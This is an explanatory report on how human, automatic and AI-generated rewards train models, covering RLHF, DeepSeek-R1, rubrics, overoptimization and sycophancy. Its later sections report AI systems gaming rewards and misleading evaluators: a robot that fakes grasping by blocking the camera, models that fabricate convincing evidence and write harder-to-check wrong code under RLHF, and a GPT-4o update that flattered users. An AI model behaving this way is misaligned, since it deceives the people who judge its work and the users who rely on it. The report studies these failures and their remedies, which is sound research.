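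These two projects made human comparisons a standard part of training language models, but their figures are now out of date. Developers have since added other sources of reward, including verifiable rewards for math and code, and a reward model can judge answers that no person reads. The 33,000 ranked prompts used for InstructGPT are therefore a poor guide to how much human judgment goes into a model in 2026, or how much of its ability comes from that judgment.

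### Robots in the real world

A real robot can't practice for millions of steps, and a bad attempt can break something, so the robot has to learn more from each human comparison. The most impressive recent results come from changing what people compare.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a robot arm on four tasks, including setting a table and moving toast onto a plate with a spatula. They noticed that it is often hard to choose which of two attempts is better overall. One attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another gets the toast onto the plate by grabbing it with the gripper, which is unhygienic. Someone forced to choose has to weigh hygiene against success, and may weigh them differently next time.

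They asked people to compare the two attempts separately on each quality that mattered, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. For the toast, people chose the qualities themselves. The reward model takes the name of a quality as input and scores each attempt on it. Its training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, summed over all the qualities.

The policy then trains to reproduce all the recorded attempts, good and bad, each labeled with its scores. After training, the researchers specify high scores, and the robot produces the kind of behavior that received them. Torne and colleagues chose this method over PPO because PPO needs too many attempts for a physical robot.

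The table gives success rates on two of the tasks, with 20 attempts per method.

| Training method | Set the table | Plate the toast |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the starting demonstrations | 68% | 15% |
| Also imitate the robot's successful attempts | 65% | 30% |
| One overall choice per pair, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% |
| One overall choice per pair, same number of labels | 77% | 10% |
| Separate choices for each quality | 94% | 70% |

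Over all four tasks, separate choices beat the next-best method by 38 percentage points, using between 239 and 325 pairs per task. Overall choices barely helped, averaging a success rate of 33 or 34 percent, compared with 31 percent for plain imitation. Collecting more of them wouldn't have solved the problem, because on the toast task about 1,500 overall choices did far worse than a similar number of separate ones from only 295 pairs.

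Twenty attempts is a small sample, and the researchers' own team collected the preferences. The weakness of overall choices may also depend on the task. In a simulated task of putting two objects into boxes, overall choices led to success 79 percent of the time, close to the 84 percent for separate choices and far above the 4 percent for imitation.

Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, used even fewer human judgments, only 100 comparisons, to train a humanoid robot to pack boxes, insert bottles into a carrier and pass a plate from one hand to the other. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposed several sets of step-by-step rewards for each attempt. The researchers kept the sets whose totals best matched the people's choices and trained a reward model on them.

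The robot then practiced, and its software compared each short piece of behavior with others that began in a similar situation and marked the top 30 percent as good. After two rounds of practice and retraining, the robot succeeded almost every time. But it had started with two hours of human demonstrations per task and a strong pretrained model, and the vision-language model wrote the rewards. The 100 comparisons only selected among those rewards, so it's hard to know how much they contributed.

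Other projects leave people out of the comparisons. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), Google's Gemini compares clips using a written description of the task. The system learned tasks both in simulation and on real robots. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) also uses a vision-language model as the judge, for a simulated robot arm. A person still writes the description, but the model makes the judgments, which are useful only if they reflect what a person would care about.

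### Recognizing what nobody could specify

For the backflip, the two-legged walk, the summaries and the carefully set table, people could recognize good behavior that they couldn't specify in a formula. *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) gives another example, a robot that peels fruit and vegetables. The robot's sensors can measure a peel's thickness, but its developers define success by a score that reflects people's overall judgment of thickness, length and continuity.

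The judges could also see most of what they needed to judge. A one-second clip is enough to show whether a robot walks on one leg or two, and a labeler can read a whole Reddit post and its summary. Qbert was harder, partly because people couldn't easily tell from a short clip what was happening.

People who couldn't specify a reward still had some idea of what they wanted. The people who judged the toast used 41 labels for the qualities they cared about. Hygiene was one, but they had no ready formula for computing it from camera images. People's criteria could also develop as they watched. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the judge first looked at whether each fold happened at all, and began to look for wrinkles once the robot could fold reliably.

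## How does a human reward signal differ from an automatic one?

In most RLHF, a program called the reward model calculates the reward at every training step, just as a program does for an automatic reward. The reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time. The difference is that a designer writes the rule behind an automatic reward, while a reward model learns its rule from people's choices, so nobody has to write it down.

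The table therefore separates a person's judgment from the reward model trained on it. The last column describes a programmed check, such as a test of whether code works.

| | Person's judgment | Reward model trained on such judgments | Programmed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can measure | Anything the person can see and understand | Whatever the choices reveal about people's preferences | Only what a designer can define and a program can access |
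| Cost per judgment | Paid time | Running a neural network | Usually very little, once the check exists |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes, or longer | Fast enough for every training step | Usually fast, but long tests take time |
| Noise | Slips and disagreements | Repeatable, with errors learned from the data | Repeatable, but can be wrong every time |
| Consistency over time | Standards shift | Fixed until retraining | Fixed until someone rewrites it |
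| Unfamiliar cases | May notice a new problem | Unreliable | Applies the same rule even if it no longer fits |
| How a policy exploits it | Looks good without being good | Finds answers that the model overrates | Passes without doing the task |
| How to audit it | Ask for reasons, measure agreement | Test it on new comparisons | Read the code and test it |

### Cost and speed

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in math, coding and logic. The model produced 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in total. At one minute per answer, one person would need more than 40 years of full-time work to check them all.

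*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes programmed checks as instant and nearly free, but the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's checks tended to be slow. The system therefore ran them while the model was writing other answers.

Building a check can also take a lot of work. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on agents that operate computer programs, explains that the instructions, the starting setup and the reward all have to fit together. Its developers therefore automated the work, and they require every check to return 0 in the starting state and 1 in a correctly finished example. A bad check can still meet this requirement. If the task is to book the cheapest flight, a check that only looks for a booking would pass, but it would also accept the most expensive flight.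 UI-Mate therefore tests separately whether each check matches its instructions.

### Errors and changing standards

A failed check is usually better evidence than a passed one, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. Suppose 10 percent of the programs a model writes are correct. All the correct ones pass the tests, but so do 5 percent of the incorrect ones. Every program that fails is then incorrect, but of the 14.5 percent that pass, only about 69 percent (10 / 14.5) are correct.

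People's errors are partly random, and even the researchers who worked on the Reddit summaries often disagreed. Collecting more judgments averages out random errors but leaves any biases that people share. A reward model can learn those biases, and a policy can then exploit them repeatedly.

People's standards also change. The person judging the folded shorts, for example, began to look for wrinkles. Such changes make old and new judgments harder to combine, but they let the standard rise as the policy improves. A reward model or a programmed check keeps the old standard until someone updates it.

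Suppose a satellite avoids one object by moving into the path of another. An operator whose display showed both objects would disapprove of the maneuver. A program that calculates only the risk from the first object would reward it. A reward model might reward or penalize it, depending on what its training comparisons included.

This kind of mistake is easiest to find in the program, because anyone who reads the code can see that it checks only one object. A reward model's rule is spread across the weights of a neural network, so an auditor has to infer it from the scores.

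### Training on correct answers alone

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed account of it in *Nature* that September. R1 is old by 2026 standards, but the account is unusually clear about what each reward did.

R1-Zero, the first stage of the research, started from a model trained to predict text, with no separate fine-tuning on human-written reasoning. Its reward was the sum of two equally weighted automatic rewards, one for accuracy and one for format.

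The model had to put its final answer to a math problem in a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For a coding problem, a program ran the model's code on test cases. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0. A separate format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers, apart from the answer. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, because Guo and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

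The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and GRPO compared their rewards. DeepSeek's version of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes more influence. Leaving format aside, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 if 4 of the 16 are correct, and 3.87 if only one is. If none is correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will have no correct answer in 85 percent of groups.

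According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), the main difficulty with verifiable rewards is generally finding rare successes, while with RLHF it is working out what people want from their noisy and varied choices.

R1-Zero's starting model already had some successes to learn from. It solved 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US math competition for high school students, and training raised this to 77.9 percent. The average human competitor scored about 38 percent. When the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7 percent. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps more often, although the reward did not directly depend on either.

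It's less clear whether verifiable rewards improve a model's reasoning or just help it produce good answers that it could already find occasionally. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this debate in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Either way, R1-Zero got much better at competition math without anyone judging its answers during RL.

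Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning because they had found these models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale RL. Retraining the models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

### What correct answers left out

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. They could still earn full marks if the answer and format were correct. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, which its RL hadn't covered. To fix these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

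1. The model learned from thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. RL used rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. The model learned from about 800,000 more examples, which included writing and other general tasks.
4. RL combined the rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The language reward is the proportion of words in the desired language. It is an automatic reward, but DeepSeek added it because people find answers in that language easier to read. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent and hardly affected math performance, but it slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek accepted this loss to give users answers they would prefer.

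No simple formula could measure helpfulness, so DeepSeek trained a reward model, as in reinforcement learning with human feedback, but used 66,000 comparisons made by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order to reduce bias toward the first or second. DeepSeek averaged the judgments, kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and made sure the preferred answers weren't longer overall. It trained a separate safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

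The table shows how scores changed. The middle column is R1 just before stage 4.

| Test | R1-Zero | Before stage 4 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 4 barely changed the math score but greatly improved the last two. But a language model scores both of those tests, and a language model also supplied the helpfulness preferences, so part of the gain may come from language models favoring similar answers. Stage 4 also added new general instructions to the training, so the reward models may not account for all of the gain.

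DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In a test described in the supplement, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces programming problems.

### AI feedback guided by principles

Anthropic had already used one language model to judge another in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where it trained an assistant to be relatively harmless without human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to these principles, then learned from the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and Anthropic used its choices to train the reward model for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

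Anthropic wanted to find ways for AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, including ones that might outperform people. It also wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it. The principles in the constitution were also visible and easy to change. If the goal changes, a developer can edit the text and have the model redo the comparisons, whereas a developer who relies on human comparisons may need people to judge thousands of new pairs.

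Human judgment still shapes the reward through the choice of principles and, less visibly, through the human writing that the judging model learned from. Readers can inspect the constitution, but it is harder for them to predict how the model will apply it to a borderline answer.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. It can be much more specific than a constitution because each prompt can have its own. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a language model to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

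r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion that a program can check.

In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150 in the first four hours, because overcorrection can cause complications. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining why the dose is only partial, and 8 for three other criteria. An answer with the full 780 as the dose could still earn 10 of the 22 points, minus 1 for failing to mention the risk.

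Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for an overall score. This worked better than adding up points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
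| Rubrics a model wrote using reference answers | 35.9% |

A model can therefore write rubrics about as useful as people's, at least for this test, but it writes better ones when given reference answers. Experts or stronger models wrote those answers, so some of the human judgment has moved from grading the model's output to preparing the reference answers.

Rubrics are open to reward hacking too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak or a strong language model as the judge. A panel of three more advanced models then checked the criteria that the judge had newly started to count as met. With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of these decisions on medical questions early in training and 65 percent by the end. This judge often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part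 criterion. With the strong judge, the panel rejected only 15 to 21 percent, and this share didn't grow.

Even a perfect judge can't apply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points but lowered their conciseness by 2.91 and their factual correctness by 0.85.

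About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. It's easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. A person who compares whole answers can penalize a fault that nobody listed, though people have biases too, such as preferring longer summaries.

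These results come from one training run per setup, and the panel consisted of language models. Its members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but people might still make different overall choices.

### Do verifiable rewards make human feedback obsolete?

R1-Zero is good evidence that reasoning can improve a great deal without human feedback. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key is hard problems, a reliable check and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a verifiable reward has no reward model whose mistakes a policy could exploit, but acknowledges that wrong answers can still pass weak tests. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever they can, and projects such as UI-Mate show that more tasks can be made verifiable.

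But Guo and colleagues also write that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. On tasks without a reliable signal, they used human annotation to create training examples and limited RL to hundreds of steps. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that verifiable rewards have worked for easily checked math and code, but not for tasks that are hard to check. Even when a task can be checked, the check usually leaves out some qualities, such as readability, which R1-Zero's solutions lacked.

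Verifiable rewards alone are therefore unlikely to make human feedback obsolete. AI feedback is more likely to replace it because it also covers tasks without a correct answer. DeepSeek used an AI judge instead of collecting 66,000 human comparisons to train its helpfulness model. It still had to decide what the judge should look for, and its instructions asked for helpful, relevant and concise answers. If such instructions leave out something that matters, a policy can score well and still be worse, as happened with the medical rubrics. Human feedback is therefore also useful for independently checking whether the automated judge rewards what people want.

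### Combining signals

Developers can use more than one signal. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

R = r_check + λ r_pref.

The combined reward is r_check + λr_pref, where r_check comes from a programmed check, r_pref comes from a reward model, and λ is the weight of the preference score. A high score on one can make up for failure on the other. For example, working code might earn 1 from the check and broken code 0, while the reward model gives a terse answer with working code 0 and a friendly answer with broken code 1.2. With λ = 1, the answer with broken code gets the higher total, 1.2 against 1. With λ = 0.5, the answer with working code does, 1 against 0.6. Since comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward model's scores, the designer has to check their spread before choosing λ.

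Another approach uses different rewards for different prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone.

Under a hard constraint, an answer that passes the check receives its preference score as the reward, and one that fails receives a fixed penalty lower than any possible preference score. If failures received 0 instead, broken code would get a higher reward than working code with a preference score of -1. A hard constraint on unsafe doses would have kept the bicarbonate answer from earning points for its arithmetic.

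Using an automatic check only as a veto suits checks that detect failure more reliably than success, because passing earns no reward by itself. For a satellite, a program could veto every plan whose estimated collision risk exceeds a limit, and a reward model trained on operators' choices could rank the rest. The veto would apply to each plan, whereas constrained RL usually limits an average over many runs. The weakness of a veto is that if every attempt fails, all of them get the same penalty, which doesn't show which came closest to passing.

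Developers can also use the signals in separate training stages, as DeepSeek did with R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that rule-based rewards come first because early reasoning skills are fragile, and that preference rewards become practical once those skills are solid. This order also lets the more reliable rule-based reward guide most of the training and gives the model less time to exploit the preference reward.

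A later training stage can still undo gains from an earlier one, as happened when Codeforces performance fell. DeepSeek therefore kept reasoning problems and their rule-based rewards in stage 4. The final model's math and coding scores were slightly higher than before that stage.

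## Where does human feedback itself fail?

DeepSeek kept its preference-based training short to limit reward hacking. A learned reward can be hacked even if everyone who supplied comparisons judged well. Human feedback can also fail because people misjudge what they see, or because they judge well but want different things.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes problems that better practice could solve within RLHF from limits that developers have to work around by other means. Reward model errors, human misjudgment and human disagreement each involve both kinds.

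### Training too hard against a reward model

A reward model learns from a sample of behavior, and RL then moves the policy away from that sample. Suppose the longer answer was better in every pair that people compared. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and keep giving higher scores as the policy's answers grow far longer than any that people judged. *Overoptimization* means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while true quality falls.

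The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the large reward model scored its answers, treating those scores as the true reward.

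Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy before RL. The true reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

R(d) = d(α - β ln d).

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. The slope of this curve is α - β ln d - β, which reaches zero at

d = exp(α/β - 1).

The true reward peaks at a distance d of exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, for example, it peaks at 2.2 when d is 7.4 and returns to zero when d is 20. Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α. Lowering β to 0.25 in the example moves the peak to d = 13.5 and raises it to 3.4.

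Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the link between score and quality weakens. They blame these answers because random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If each score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both vary by the same amount, answers that score 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better, but higher-scoring answers will still be better on average.

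### What later work changed

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length during training didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

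The effect of the policy's size is less settled. Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, but policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result comes from only two sizes. It also cites mixed evidence. A 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one under DPO-like methods, but more capable agents in other settings often exploited flawed rewards more. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for systems that can actively manipulate the reward model, which the policies they tested could not do.

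They also found no clean rule for the number of comparisons, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√(min(ln M, K)).

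With few comparisons, letting the policy move further from the reference gains nothing, and more comparisons add little if the policy stays close to the reference. The gain also grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M, because it depends on the logarithm of M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For the smallest reward model they trained, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true reward, while a straight line in M explained 57 percent. But ln M explained almost as much, 99.0 percent. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human labels or train a policy with RL. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

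### Penalties, fresh labels and ensembles

The KL penalty is the usual defense against overoptimization. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect as stopping training early. At the same KL distance from the initial policy, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same true reward. The penalty therefore helps only if it stops the policy near the peak of true reward, and the reward model's own score can't show where that peak is. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

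Fresh labels attack the cause, because people get to judge the new behavior. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the formula gives

R = d(α - β ln d + β ln k).

In the example, stopping at 7.4 after two rounds instead of one adds about 1.5 to the true reward. Each further gain of 1.5 requires doubling the number of rounds again, to four and then to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from retraining. But Gao and colleagues calculated this effect without testing it, and they assumed that α and β stay the same in every round.

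Ensembles of reward models, which Christiano and colleagues used to choose questions, can also limit overoptimization. If three models score an answer 4.1, 4.0 and 0.5, a cautious developer can use the lowest score, so the policy gains little from an answer that only two of them overrate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists ensembles as a practical remedy, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it. Models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, such as overrating long answers, and then taking the lowest score doesn't help.

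More comparisons, larger reward models and earlier stopping can prevent much of the overoptimization, but not all of it. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards that disagree at all are nearly always hackable. These remedies also depend on correct labels. If people consistently choose the wrong answer, a better reward model will predict that wrong choice more accurately.

### Judges who can't see the mistake

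An early example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people taught a simulated robot to grasp an object by comparing video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. People comparing new clips from the same camera angle would have rewarded the trick again. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

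A judge's mistakes about a long argument or a complicated program are harder to fix. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such mistakes more common. One language model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Another model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

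The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two language models. The other learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage. After training, 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RL.

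| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RL | Wrong answers judged correct, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

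Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The reasons differed between the tasks. The question-answering model already made up evidence before RL, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical. After RL, the made-up evidence was more convincing, and the arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests they wrote themselves. An incorrect program typically failed the first of these tests before RL, but some passed all of them afterward.

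The evaluators hadn't become lazy, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RL. The researchers also trained models directly on correctness, using the known answers. Those models did get better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than RL itself.

The result for programs is weaker evidence about human feedback than the table suggests, because the reward was automatic. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because it resembled how the students checked programs, and it correlated with the students' judgments almost as well as those judgments correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63). The models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and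 judges with more time might have caught more errors.

Training makes highly rated answers more common, and some answers get high ratings because their mistakes are hard to find. A model could therefore produce the results in these experiments without intending to deceive.

### Answers that people want to hear

A judge may also see a mistake and approve of it anyway. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them.

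On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included new ways of using memory and fresher data, so the ratings are a likely cause but not the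 only possible one.

The review before release shows how this kind of failure can go unnoticed. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial couldn't independently check the new reward, because both depended on whether users liked the answers. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics look good.

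### How a slight bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training should increase agreement with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, it should do so when responses that agree score higher, on average, than responses that correct the user. The size of the effect also depends on how often the model agreed before this training.

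Suppose every answer that agrees with the false belief scores 0.4 higher than every answer that corrects it, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 69 percent of the time afterward, while one that agreed only 2 percent of the time will agree about 4 percent of the time. Training on a biased reward therefore does the most damage where the model's answers were already split.

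Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without getting a higher average score than corrections. Suppose people compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth. In a Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher than each of the nine and 4.6 lower than the tenth, so the corrections have a slightly higher average score.

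Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistaken guess above correction. They added a mistaken guess to each factual question, generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers also had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

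Reward models may get this bias from people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

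| Set of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (site users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | -2.3 |

Overall, people slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, and much of that preference is appropriate because the user was right. This weakens the popular explanation that people simply reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena users strongly favored agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships, while participants in Community Alignment slightly favored correction. The result depends on who the judges are and what instructions they receive.

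These findings are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues. A bias that is small on average can be large for some kinds of questions, and optimization amplifies it there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims might learn to reward agreement in general.

Replacing people with automated judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make an automated judge favor sycophantic answers. They trained a small language model using rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. Emphasizing them led to inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often, a modest effect given that the researchers chose the values to produce it.

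One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps RL from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. Applying the penalty requires a program that can recognize both false beliefs and agreement with them. A policy could exploit that program's errors too, for example by implying agreement without stating it.

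### Help for the judges

Another approach is to help people judge. A second language model, called a critic, can point out possible errors in an answer before a person decides whether to approve it. Two models can also debate, each defending a different answer. Wen and colleagues list other forms of help, such as splitting a task into smaller parts and generating test cases for a program.

The idea is sound because checking a specific objection is usually easier than finding it. A student who approved a faulty program after four tests might reject it at once if a critic supplied an input that crashes it. Wen and colleagues cite two encouraging results. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critics help catch bugs in code written by language models, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate leads to more truthful answers.

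But Wen and colleagues note that most work of this kind hasn't tested the help on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here because RL against human approval tends to leave behind the errors that people miss. They also tried to detect faulty programs themselves, by adapting a method that reads a model's internal activity. That method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from ordinary RLHF.

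A critic may also learn to invent faults if developers train it to produce objections that people find convincing. Objections that a person or a program can verify, such as an input that crashes the code, are safer than ones that only sound right.

People can correct many of their misjudgments if they have a better view of what the system did, more time and good critics. But when a system does work that people can't evaluate even with help, their comparisons mostly reflect which answer looks better, however careful they are.

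### When people disagree

Even the researchers who worked on the Reddit summaries agreed on 73 percent of pairs. If they were all equally likely to side with the majority on every pair, that likelihood would be about 84 percent, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. People can also disagree when there is a correct answer. Students' judgments of the same programs had a correlation of 0.63.

Some of this disagreement is error. The rest comes from people who want different things, and pooled comparisons can't tell the two apart. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 60 percent of the time. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers A and often chooses carelessly. Or perhaps 60 percent of people firmly want A and 40 percent firmly want B. The Bradley-Terry model gives both cases the same gap in scores:

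ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

Asking the same people again would help to distinguish them, because people with firm preferences would repeat their choices.

A gap of 0.41 is small, but its effect on the policy depends on the weight of the KL penalty. The table is for a reference policy that gives A and B equally often.

| Weight of the KL penalty | How often the policy gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
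| 0.1 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

With no penalty, a policy that maximizes reward always gives A, because any chance of giving B lowers the average reward. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49. Swamy and colleagues point out that if people are evenly divided, a small error in the reward model is enough to make the policy choose one side almost every time.

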